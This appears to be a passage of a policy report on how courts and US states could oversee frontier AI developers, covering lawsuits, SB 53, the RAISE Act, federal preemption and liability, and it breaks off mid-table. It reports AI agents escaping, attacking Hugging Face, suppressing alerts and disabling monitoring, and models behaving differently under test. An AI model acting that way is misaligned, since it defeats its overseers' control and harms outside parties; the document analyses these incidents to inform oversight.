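The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own statements. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent risk that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". They also say that the companies don't fully understand their models, can't reliably control them and have already let some of them attack outsiders. The nonprofits argue that if all this is true, the only safe course is to stop.

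The nonprofits must first show standing. Since California voters tightened the UCL in 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours helping doctors deal with an Aetna policy. The nonprofits may have done similar work, but it counts only if they did it in response to the practices they are challenging and not just to prepare for the lawsuit.

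The nonprofits must also identify a legal duty that the companies are breaking. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- letting AI models recursively improve themselves
- building artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
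- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain

The hacking claim has the strongest legal basis because breaking into a computer is already illegal, though the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent. No law forbids a company from building artificial general intelligence. The nonprofits argue that doing so would be a public nuisance, but the companies can reply that California considered a ban on unreasonably risky models in SB 1047 and rejected it. SB 53 expressly leaves other legal remedies in place, which weakens any argument that it blocks the nuisance claim.

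Causation is hard to prove because the catastrophe hasn't happened. The UCL lets a court stop a company that "proposes to engage" in an unfair practice, so the nonprofits don't have to wait for victims. But judges usually want more than a possibility of harm before they forbid a practice. When California judges consider a temporary injunction, they weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. This could help the nonprofits, since extinction would outweigh any loss of profit, but the judge still has to believe the danger is real.

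A plaintiff could probably use Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance of disaster against Anthropic, because courts generally allow a company's own statements as evidence against it. A 25 percent chance is also far too high to call a tail risk. But the estimate was his personal judgment about AI in general. A judge couldn't use it to determine how much of the danger comes from Anthropic's next model, or how much would remain if five American companies stopped and developers elsewhere kept going.

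The companies can also object on free speech grounds. American courts have treated computer code as a form of speech, but they have let governments restrict what code does. In 2001, a federal appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. Under this reasoning, an order to keep agents off the internet would probably survive. A ban on developing better models would be more vulnerable to a free speech challenge, especially if it also stopped researchers from publishing their work.

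The greatest obstacle may be that California judges can decline to hear a UCL case that would require them to make complicated economic policy. An appeals court did so in 2001, when a hospital district challenged how a health insurer passed financial risk to a medical group. The nonprofits' case would require a judge to weigh possible cures against possible catastrophes, decide what makes one model "more capable" than another, and consider competition with China. The nonprofits can respond that the judge should hear the case because there is no regulator to defer to.

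The companies also face a suit with the opposite complaint, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development, Bot Mutiny notes, citing CBS News. A court order to stop would at least spare the companies this problem, because they would be obeying a judge rather than agreeing among themselves.

The nonprofits are unlikely to win a general freeze. They have a better chance of winning a narrower order that bars developers from running agents on computers with internet access without safeguards. The order would apply to all five developers, so it would also address OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out.

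### What would show that courts can prevent harm

If a jury awards damages to Adam Raine's parents, the money will compensate them for a harm that has already happened. The award may lead other developers to take more care, but for rare disasters it matters more whether a judge will make a company act before anyone is hurt.

If the judge grants Florida's motion and requires independent checks before OpenAI trains another model, and the order survives an appeal, it could be the first sign that a state can impose a preventive safety rule without passing a law. The order would also have to come quickly to keep up with AI development. A temporary injunction is one of the fastest tools a court has, but Florida's motion had been pending for more than six weeks by mid-November. At the rate METR measured, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete grows by about a third in that time.

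The most valuable ruling in California would be that repeated escapes are a public nuisance even if they injure nobody, because states could then sue over near misses. A court order requiring OpenAI to disclose its records of all the escapes would also help, and could come long before a trial.

A ruling that product liability covers models a company uses only internally would also be important. Product liability normally applies to things a company sells or supplies, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models OpenAI had not released. Without such a ruling, victims of the next escape would have to rely mainly on negligence or nuisance claims.

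A judge would also need a way to check whether a company was obeying an order. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A court-appointed monitor who only read the company's logs could therefore miss the behaviour the order was meant to stop. The monitor would need to stage escapes to see whether OpenAI caught them, and the judge would have to be willing to halt the experiments if the company missed them.

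## Can state governments oversee frontier developers?

A judge can appoint a monitor for one company at the end of a lawsuit, but a state that wants to check every frontier developer before anything goes wrong needs a permanent oversight program. That program would need legal powers, technical staff, money, access to models, secure handling of secrets, and some authority over models that companies use only internally. California and New York can already demand information from developers, but they have few people to evaluate it and no right to test models.

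### Legal authority

In California, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and the attorney general sues companies that break SB 53. The Department of Technology recommends changes to the law each year, according to the Governor of California (2025).

New York has put more power in a single agency, the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. The RAISE Act's new office within DFS can write rules, and it will evaluate large developers and publish a yearly report, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that DFS can now oversee large AI developers in any line of business, not just finance.

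The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out that New York's law applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York, while California's has no such limit. This makes little difference for a popular chatbot, which New Yorkers use. But a model that a company tested only on its own computers in Texas might fall outside New York's law.

Both laws also define a reportable incident narrowly. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said Newsom should have signed his earlier, stronger bill. New York might not have received a report either, because the RAISE Act counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury (IRMI, *The New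 York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*).

### California's staff and money

California's governor asked for ten positions in the 2026–27 budget to carry out SB 53. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists two at Cal OES, costing $618,000, and eight at the attorney general's Department of Justice, costing $2.2 million. The California State Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approved both requests. The $2.8 million total is about 3% of what the Great American AI Act would authorise each year for the federal testing centre.

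Cal OES asked for two positions for frontier AI and, in the same budget, three to help cities and counties plan for rescuing pets in evacuations. But SB 53 mostly requires the office to receive reports, which doesn't take a large team. Cal OES also has about 1,900 positions and runs the state's cybersecurity centre, so it could find extra help in an emergency.

Cal OES has a less reassuring record with complicated technology. It expected to finish a new 9-1-1 call system by 2022. It paused the project in 2024 after some dispatch centres reported lost calls and outages, and it now expects to finish in 2030. The state has already spent $456.6 million on the system. The committee's staff complained that earlier updates from Cal OES had left out or understated serious problems. Judging a safety report differs from building a telephone network, but both require officials to notice when a technology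 company's assurances are wrong.

The attorney general's eight positions look more adequate. His department asked for three positions to pursue illegal online gambling and expected them to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that rate, eight people could handle roughly three to five cases at a time, which might be enough for a handful of frontier developers. But AI cases will probably need more expert help. Eichelberger (2026) reports that the department wanted 16 extra positions for antitrust work.

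The department can find money for work that matters to the state. It expected to spend $34 million in 2025–26 on disputes with the Trump administration, about 15 times its SB 53 request. But the fund that supports its consumer protection cases is nearly empty, partly because the state borrowed $280 million from it. The committee expected the fund's balance to fall from $216 million to $1.9 million over two years.

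Hiring may be harder than budgeting. One writer of the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues has since joined Cal OES, so the state can attract people who know the subject. But another has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, has gone to OpenAI.

Nobody outside the government can yet tell how much work SB 53 has created. Cal OES had not published a count of incident reports by early December 2026, and its first public summary isn't due until January. A low count could mean that developers had few accidents, or that most of their accidents fell outside the law's definition of an incident.

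### Choices California still has to make

Ziosi and colleagues expect California's early decisions about how to apply SB 53 to shape its handling of AI risk for years. They single out decisions about which companies the law should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

Covering more companies would catch dangerous models from smaller developers, but it would give the same few officials more documents to read. If California lowered its revenue threshold without hiring more officials, it might check the most dangerous companies less carefully.

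The level of detail in a framework determines whether anyone can show that a company broke it. Almost any test would satisfy a promise to "assess biological risks before release". If a developer promises that 50 people without laboratory training will try a set of tasks with the model's help, and that it will delay the release if more than five succeed, an official can check the records. But a very detailed promise may tie the company to a test that soon becomes outdated.

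Sorting incidents is difficult because members of the public can also send reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. If 100 people a week complained about strange chatbot answers and each complaint took an hour to check, two full-time employees could not keep up, even if they read no developers' reports. Officials could read developers' reports first, but some of the most useful warnings may come from outsiders, as when OpenAI learned of the July attack from Hugging Face.

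### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) got its first full-time hire in September 2026, Spangler reports, a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. By mid-November it had opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes.

New York seems ready to collect forms on time, but it's much less clear that it can evaluate their contents. The state attorney general announced her own AI enforcement unit only on 17 November, six weeks before the law takes effect.

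DIGIT has a better source of money than its Californian counterpart. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says that large developers will pay a share of the department's costs for running the disclosure system. If the office cost $12 million a year and six developers shared the bill, each would pay $2 million on average. A $12 million budget would buy far more expertise than California has asked for, without taking money from schools or hospitals.

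Illinois will rely on private auditors, so it may need fewer technical staff of its own. The audits don't begin until 2028, and there is no evidence yet about whether Illinois officials could recognise a bad audit.

### Access to models

Without a right to test models, state officials can do little more than a paying customer can. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a state with only a customer's access could miss something important even if it hired excellent people.

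California's attorney general can demand documents. At the end of September 2026, Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that Bonta wanted more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

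The subpoena came about ten weeks after OpenAI announced the attack. Bonta says the company answered mostly with material that was already public, and he sued in November. His experience shows that a state can start a serious investigation with a small team, but that a company can delay it for months. A subpoena also can't obtain results from any safety test OpenAI never ran.

### Secrets and internal models

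A state that collects information about dangerous models has to protect it from thieves and hostile governments. California has made a reasonable start. Cal OES must limit reports about internal models to staff with a specific need to see them, according to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, and the law exempts incident reports from public records requests. The office also has experience with sensitive information, because it oversees the state's system for assessing security threats.

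These reports contain few secrets, however. An incident report could fit in a paragraph, since it must give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. For internal models, large developers send a summary of their risk assessments, so officials see the company's conclusions but not the test results behind them.

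A state that ran its own tests would have to protect far more valuable material, because a stolen copy of an unreleased model would be useful to criminals for years. The safest arrangement is probably for state examiners to work inside the developer's building, on the developer's computers, and take away only their notes. This would also let them see models that the public never uses, but it would require a law giving them access.

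### Penalties and revenue

The maximum penalty per violation is $1 million in California, and $3 million in New York after a first violation. To see how much this would hurt, divide the penalty by the company's annual revenue and multiply by the 8,760 hours in a year. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion, so it took the company about 40 minutes to earn $1 million:

$1 million ÷ $13 billion × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.67 hours

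| Company | Annual revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue | Time to earn $1 million | Time to earn $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer at the revenue threshold | $500 million | 0.2% | 17.5 hours | 2.2 days |
| OpenAI (2025) | About $13 billion | 0.008% | 40 minutes | 2 hours |
| Meta (2025) | $201 billion | 0.0005% | 2.6 minutes | 8 minutes |

Suppose OpenAI skipped a test it had promised to run and released a model one day earlier. Its 2025 revenue was about $36 million a day, so if the earlier release raised that day's revenue by 3 percent, OpenAI would bring in more than $1 million extra. It would gain more than it lost even if California was certain to catch it and win the maximum penalty.

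A court could find many violations, but at $1 million each, it would take 130 for the fines to reach 1 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. In New York, where the penalty rises after the first violation, it would take 44. A lawsuit can also embarrass a company in front of customers or expose its records, and executives probably worry more about that than about the fine.

### What made California's car rules work

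Optimists about state regulation often cite California's rules on car exhaust. In the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that exhaust was a main source of Los Angeles smog. California set the country's first tailpipe standards in 1966, and Congress soon gave the state special permission to keep stricter rules than the federal government's. Other states later got the right to copy them. Carmakers did not want to lose such a large market, so they built cleaner cars.

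The Volkswagen scandal shows both the strength and the limits of this system. From 2008 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that turned the pollution controls fully on only when it detected an official test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. California's regulators missed this for about six years. Then a team at West Virginia University measured the cars on the road and found far more pollution than the laboratory tests had shown.

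California's engineers ran their own tests and kept rejecting Volkswagen's explanations. In 2015 they and the federal Environmental Protection Agency refused to approve its 2016 diesel models until the company explained the difference, and Volkswagen then admitted what it had done.

The regulators succeeded because they had a laboratory, engineers who understood engines, the power to keep a car off the market, and a way to measure pollution in grams per mile. California has none of these advantages with frontier AI. No laboratory instrument can measure how likely a model is to escape, and a model that recognises a test may behave misleadingly during it, as Volkswagen's cars did.

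Building that expertise also took decades and a lot of money. The state's newest emissions laboratory, opened in Riverside in 2021, cost about $419 million, roughly 150 times the yearly funding request for SB 53. California is unlikely to solve the measurement problem with ten people, though a large budget wouldn't solve it either.

### What made New York's bank supervision work

New York's Department of Financial Services is a closer model, because it supervises a few powerful companies that hold confidential information. It can revoke a bank's licence to operate in the state. In August 2012 it accused Standard Chartered, a British bank, of hiding about $250 billion of transactions with Iranian clients, and ordered the bank to explain why it should keep its licence. Eight days later the bank agreed to pay $340 million and accept an on-site monitor who would report to the department.

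DFS can also examine the companies it regulates. Since 2017 it has required banks and insurers to run cybersecurity programmes, report serious breaches within 72 hours and certify each year that they comply. Residential Mortgage Services, a lender, certified its compliance but did not report a break-in to an employee's email account in 2019. DFS discovered it during a routine examination the following year, and the company paid $1.5 million. If DFS had relied on companies' reports, as the RAISE Act mostly does, it might never have learned of the break-in.

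A state that has regularly examined banks for generations can still miss a fast-growing problem. New York's Department of Financial Services closed Signature Bank in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and its own review of the failure identified staffing as one of the weaknesses in its supervision.

DIGIT has the department's name and can presumably learn from its examiners, but it lacks their main powers. It can't refuse to register a developer on the grounds that the developer's models are dangerous. DFS has some indirect influence over developers because banks buy AI. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a senior New York regulator has told banks and insurers that the launch of powerful new models may require them to update their cyber risk assessments. If a bank had to see evidence of a developer's security before buying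 its model, the developer would have a commercial reason to provide it, but this would do little about models the developer never sells.

### How states could get more capacity

California plans to use the expertise of private verifiers. SB 813 gives the state until January 2028 to settle the criteria for choosing them. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, moves that deadline up to 1 May 2027. It also tells officials to study whether large developers should have to let verifiers work inside their laboratories, and whether companies should report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model.

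On-site verifiers would solve much of the access problem. The state would still need some experts of its own, because officials can't judge a verifier without knowing whether its tests are good. California could begin by having its own staff repeat a sample of each verifier's tests.

States could charge developers fees to pay for expert oversight. A proposed ballot initiative would create a seven-member California AI Safety Commission with powers to investigate developers, issue emergency orders and sometimes delay an increase in a model's abilities. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which developers would cover through fees and penalties. The yearly fee could reach 0.5 percent of a company's revenue from California, and fines could reach 20 percent.

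A company that earned $1 billion a year in California would pay a fee of up to $5 million. Six such companies would pay up to $30 million in total, more than ten times the SB 53 request. Each would face a maximum fine of $200 million, which its executives would find hard to ignore. A regulator that depends on six companies for its budget might become reluctant to upset them, though a fee fixed in advance by law reduces that danger.

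States could also share confidential safety reports with each other. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes doing this through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would cost little and improve oversight, since the same companies report to several states and one state may notice a pattern that another has missed.

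States would oversee frontier developers better if they shared staff. State bank supervisors already examine some large payment companies jointly. If California, New York and Illinois could each afford five specialists, together they would have 15, enough for separate teams on computer security, biology and the behaviour of AI agents. The states would have to agree on who directs the shared staff and who may see their findings. They would also have to pay well enough to compete with the companies they were examining, or accept that many specialists would stay only a few years.

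### What would show that a state can verify a safety claim

A state could show that it can oversee frontier developers by testing a single claim, such as a developer's promise that its monitoring will stop any agent that tries to reach the internet without permission. State examiners would stage the escape attempts themselves, on a day they chose, and publish their conclusion and how confident they were in it. If the monitoring failed, they would test it again after the company said it had fixed the problem.

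The examiners should also have to pass a test. A laboratory could prepare several models, some with a hidden dangerous behaviour, and ask the state's team to identify which ones have it, as Marks and colleagues did with their four teams. If the examiners missed half of them, the public would know that a clean report from that team was weak evidence of safety.

The most convincing evidence would be a case like Volkswagen or Residential Mortgage Services, where officials found something the company had hidden or overlooked. No American state has yet made such a discovery about a frontier model.

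## Do differing state laws help or hinder, and can Washington override them?

A state that would miss a false safety claim on its own might still be useful as one of several checking the same company, but the company then has to answer to all of them. President Trump considers that burden too heavy. In his order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he criticizes "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes".

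### Fifty sets of rules or three?

Twenty-nine states enacted AI laws in the first half of 2026, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). But many of these laws cover particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or making fake nude photos. Only California, New York and Illinois have laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and New York and Illinois took most of their definitions from California. A developer that reports an accident to all three states within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline.

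People who want a single national rule can reply that the number of states with such laws may grow from three to thirty, and that states may stop copying one another. Newsom's November recommendations would give California its own minimum standards, and New York's new office can write further disclosure rules. If the two states required different tests for virus-making skills, a developer would have to run both. That would be a nuisance, but the developer could obey both laws. Obeying both would be impossible only if one state required something that another prohibited, and the three current laws don't seem to do this.

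A better objection is that if the strictest large state in effect sets the rule for the whole country, a Texan who thinks California's rules are holding back a useful medical model can't vote against the legislators who wrote them.

### What does compliance cost?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what the three frontier laws cost developers. The best-known figures on differing state laws concern privacy. In *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, estimated that 50 state privacy laws would cost out-of-state businesses about $100 billion a year. It based this figure on assumptions about compliance work and lost business, and assumed every state would pass a law. Privacy laws also apply to a huge number of ordinary businesses, far more than the handful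 of developers subject to the heaviest frontier duties.

The cost per company is a better guide. In 2019, economists working for California's attorney general estimated that a business with more than 500 employees would spend about $2 million at first to comply with the state's privacy law. They based the estimate partly on a survey of what companies expected to spend. If a frontier law cost the same, three laws would cost a developer $6 million and 50 would cost $100 million, even if it could reuse none of its work. The $100 million is less than 1 percent of OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue. For a developer that just met the $500 million revenue test, 50 laws would cost 20 percent of revenue, but three would cost 1.2 percent.

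This comparison is rough. Illinois's yearly audits could cost far more than a privacy notice, and the work may fall on safety researchers who would otherwise be testing models. But the burden would have to be many times larger than this to hold back the biggest developers.

### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied the ban to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him, then abandoned it and proposed removing the ban from the bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

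The vote makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium after the compromise collapsed. Some of the other 98 senators who voted to remove it would probably accept a federal law that replaced state rules with national ones, whereas the moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with any federal safety duty.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn, using the annual defence bill, and dropped the idea in early December. Trump signed his order a few days later.

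### What the December order has achieved

The order gave several officials tasks, most of them with deadlines:

| Official or agency | Task | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up a task force to sue over state AI laws | Done on 9 January 2026 |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state laws by 11 March | Not published by late June |
| Commerce Department | Make listed states ineligible for some broadband money | Notice not published by late September |
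| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state AI laws | Draft in July |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national disclosure standard that overrides state ones | Waiting for the Commerce list |
| White House advisers | Recommend a law for Congress to pass | Framework in March |

Only the Justice Department met its March deadline, according to WLF (2026), a commentary by Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom for the Washington Legal Foundation. The FCC's task matters most for frontier safety because the three state laws rely mainly on disclosure. But it is far from clear that Congress has given the FCC, which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, any power over AI models.

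The broadband threat covers only money left over after a state has paid for its networks. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reports that up to $21 billion is on hold until the Commerce Department issues guidance. The delay affects states whether or not they have passed AI laws, and the Republican senators Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy have joined Democrats in complaining about it. Even so, Tech Policy Press suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws, without much reducing the number of laws.

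Under the order, the law that Trump's advisers were to propose to Congress had to exempt state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the government's own use of AI. The exemptions apply only to that proposal, so they don't stop the task force from challenging a child safety law in court.

### Colorado and Minnesota

The law firm Baker Botts notes that the Attorney General chairs the task force and that the Solicitor General's office, which argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court, has a seat. So far, though, the Justice Department's two best-known interventions have been in cases that xAI started.

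Colorado passed a law in 2024 to stop algorithms from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. It was the only state law that Trump's order mentioned. xAI sued over the law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. The department argued that the law denied people equal protection by making an exception for algorithms that discriminate in order to increase diversity (Justice Department, 2026). Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day, and legislators then replaced the law with a narrower one. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that by July the law at the centre of the federal campaign no longer existed.

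The federal government therefore got what it wanted within weeks, but it did not get a court ruling that it could use against other states. It was also lucky that Colorado's governor had doubted the law since he signed it and that legislators had already postponed it once. A state more committed to its law might have continued to defend it.

It isn't certain that the task force handled this case. The department didn't tell Axios whether the case was part of the task force's work. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's press statement never mentioned the task force, and that the department's complaint made no argument about effects on other states, which was one of the order's main objections to state laws.

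Minnesota resisted more strongly. Its law, in force from 1 August 2026, forbids companies to let users turn photos of real people into realistic nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued five days before the law took effect, claiming that it restricts free speech. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI but did not join this case as a party, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Minnesota says it passed the law partly to fight child sexual abuse material, so the case shows that the order's child safety exemption does little to restrain the department.

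The trial judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue. He did not discuss whether the company was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. A company can thus get a state law suspended before any court decides whether it is constitutional.

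Nobody appears to have challenged any of the three frontier safety laws in court. New York's RAISE Act is the likeliest target. Two members of Congress asked the Commerce Department in February to put it on the list of burdensome laws, S&P Global Market Intelligence reports, and Hayden (2026) writes in *Patchwork or Consensus* that the administration has called it "woke". One reason nobody has sued may be that the Justice Department has relied on a company willing to do so. Several leading developers already publish safety frameworks, and suing to avoid explaining their safety tests would look bad. Jung notes in his WLF commentary that the department would have more difficulty in cases it brought alone.

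### What the Constitution allows

The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not burden that trade too much, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause. The investment firm a16z, which owns stakes in many AI companies, argues that some state AI proposals violate it, though it acknowledges that the Supreme Court has recently narrowed the rule.

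The Court did so in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* in 2023. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very cramped pens. Californians eat a lot of pork but raise few pigs, so the law mostly affected farmers elsewhere. The farmers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in states such as Iowa. All nine justices refused to treat a state law as invalid merely because it changes how businesses operate in other states, though the vote against the farmers was five to four.

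*Ross* makes SB 53 harder to challenge. The law treats Californian companies like any others, and most of the leading developers are in California. Six of the justices in *Ross* would still let a court strike down a law whose burden on interstate trade clearly outweighs its local benefits, but a challenger would have to prove a substantial burden, which would be difficult at $2 million per law.

AI developers have one argument that the farmers lacked, which is that they can't sensibly train a separate model for each state. A farmer can keep some pigs in larger pens and send those to California. A court might also object if California penalised a company for training a model in Texas that nobody in California ever used. New York's law is safer on this point because it requires some link to the state.

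Free speech may be the stronger argument against disclosure laws. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, but courts usually let it require plain facts about a product, such as its calories. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation. The court thought this forced the companies to take a position on controversial subjects.

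A report that a model's weights were stolen on 3 May is closer to a factual disclosure like a calorie count. An assessment of whether a model could cause a catastrophe involves more opinion, so a developer could argue that California is forcing it to join a political debate. Federal lawyers have evidently thought of this argument, since the December order directs the Commerce Department to look for disclosure rules that violate the First Amendment. But the First Amendment also limits Congress, so a ruling against SB 53's safety reports would threaten any federal law that required the same reports.

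The administration also argues that existing federal law overrides some state laws. In its draft statement, the FTC says a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" if it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, because requiring a model to change a true answer would deceive customers. The International Center for Law & Economics, which favours light regulation, replied that it knew of no state AI law that would prevent a company from also obeying the FTC Act. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objected that the agency can't preempt state laws that Congress hasn't preempted. The argument is even weaker against the frontier laws, since a company doesn't deceive anyone by publishing an honest safety report.

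### Floors and ceilings in the federal bills

Congress can avoid most of these arguments by passing a law that states expressly which state rules it overrides. The main proposals differ a great deal:

| Proposal | Effect on state frontier safety laws | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Stops enforcement for ten years | Ceiling, with no federal safety rules beneath it |
| Great American AI Act | Overrides rules aimed at model development for three years | Temporary ceiling |
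| FRONTIER Act, July version | Overrides stronger state rules | Ceiling |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Leaves stronger state rules in place | Floor |
| SAFE AI Act | Leaves stronger state rules in place | Floor |
| MONITOR Act | Leaves stronger state rules in place | Floor |
| Trump America AI Act | Overrides state rules that conflict with it | Depends on what courts count as a conflict |

The Great American AI Act shows how hard it is to divide authority over AI between the states and Washington. States would keep most of their power to regulate models after deployment and could still enforce general laws, so California's nuisance suit against OpenAI would probably survive. But the act would suspend state rules aimed specifically at developing models. If an agent escaped during testing, as OpenAI's did in July, a state might no longer be able to require a report under its frontier law. States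 would therefore lose some of their power over unreleased models, which may be more dangerous than the chatbots on sale.

Another bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have the federal testing centre help agencies write voluntary best practices. Jung thinks this could let federal agencies occupy the whole field and so implicitly override state law. That seems doubtful, because courts rarely find that voluntary advice overrides a binding state duty.

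The case for a federal ceiling on state rules is strongest if the federal regulator is good. Companies would follow one set of rules, and the experts would work in one place. But if a president left the regulator without staff, no state could step in. Congress could guard against this by overriding state audits only while federal auditors were actually doing the same work. It could also replace three incident forms with one and send a copy of each report to every state, which would cut much of the duplication while leaving states free to act.

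Democrats are about to take over Congress, so political conditions now favour a federal floor, meaning minimum standards that states can exceed. But Trump could veto such a bill, so a compromise may well include a temporary ceiling that blocks stronger state laws for a limited time.

### A second line of defence?

Suppose three states each have an even chance of catching a false safety claim. If they investigate independently, all three will miss it only one time in eight (0.5^3). But if they all rely on the company's summary of its own tests, whatever misleads one state will probably mislead the others, and the chance that all three miss the claim will stay close to one in two.

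Overlap can also make each authority less careful. If each of three states did less because it expected the others to look, and its chance of catching the claim fell to 20 percent, all three would miss it about 51 percent of the time (0.8^3), which is no better than one diligent state would do alone.

When states copy each other's AI laws, companies can comply more cheaply, but one state's law is less likely to cover what another's misses. The July attack on Hugging Face, for instance, probably did not have to be reported under California's or New York's rules, which share the same gap. Federal testing was voluntary and could not have filled it.

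State and federal officials also disagree about whether new AI laws are needed. In September, 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to set up a comprehensive system for regulating AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Five days later, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws* (Charles, 2026) reported that the US Attorney General thought none were needed. The Justice Department has since formed a group to coordinate its criminal and civil AI cases (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026), but the group can only enforce existing laws.

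Overlap has worked better since the attack became public. At least ten states now have cases against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight that sued in October used the same lawyers and many identical passages. But the states filed separately, so if one judge rejects an argument, another may accept it. A developer with political allies in one state capital, or in the White House, would still have to defend itself elsewhere.

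This evidence suggests that having many authorities gives the public several chances to respond to a known accident, but much less protection against one that nobody has noticed. For rare disasters, protection against unnoticed accidents matters more. If Washington set minimum standards and employed its own testers, it would add this protection, because the testers would examine the models while the states continued to read the reports.

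Better evidence could change this judgement. Developers could publish how many hours they spend complying with each state's law, especially how many the second and third laws add to the first. States could count the incidents, false statements and skipped tests that one of them caught and the others missed. If the additional state laws catch a lot and add little work, Congress has good reason not to override them. If the states collect the same forms and find the same problems, a federal limit on state rules would lose very little, provided that a federal body did that work instead. Illinois's first public summary of incidents isn't due until January 2029, so a full comparison is at least two years away unless the states let researchers see the reports sooner.

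## Can anyone pay for or insure an AI catastrophe?

The leading AI developers are now worth more than a trillion dollars each, but a bad enough accident could do many times that much harm. Insurers don't sell coverage near that scale, and many are starting to exclude smaller AI losses from ordinary policies. Victims or taxpayers would therefore bear most of the loss from such an accident.

### Shavell's judgment-proof problem

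*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that people and companies have less incentive to be careful when they are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay what a court could award. Someone with $30,000 who might do $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it cost only $30,000. In the same way, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

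Suppose an AI developer has $1 trillion in assets, and its new model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $20 trillion of harm. A safeguard that costs $5 billion would halve that chance.

| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
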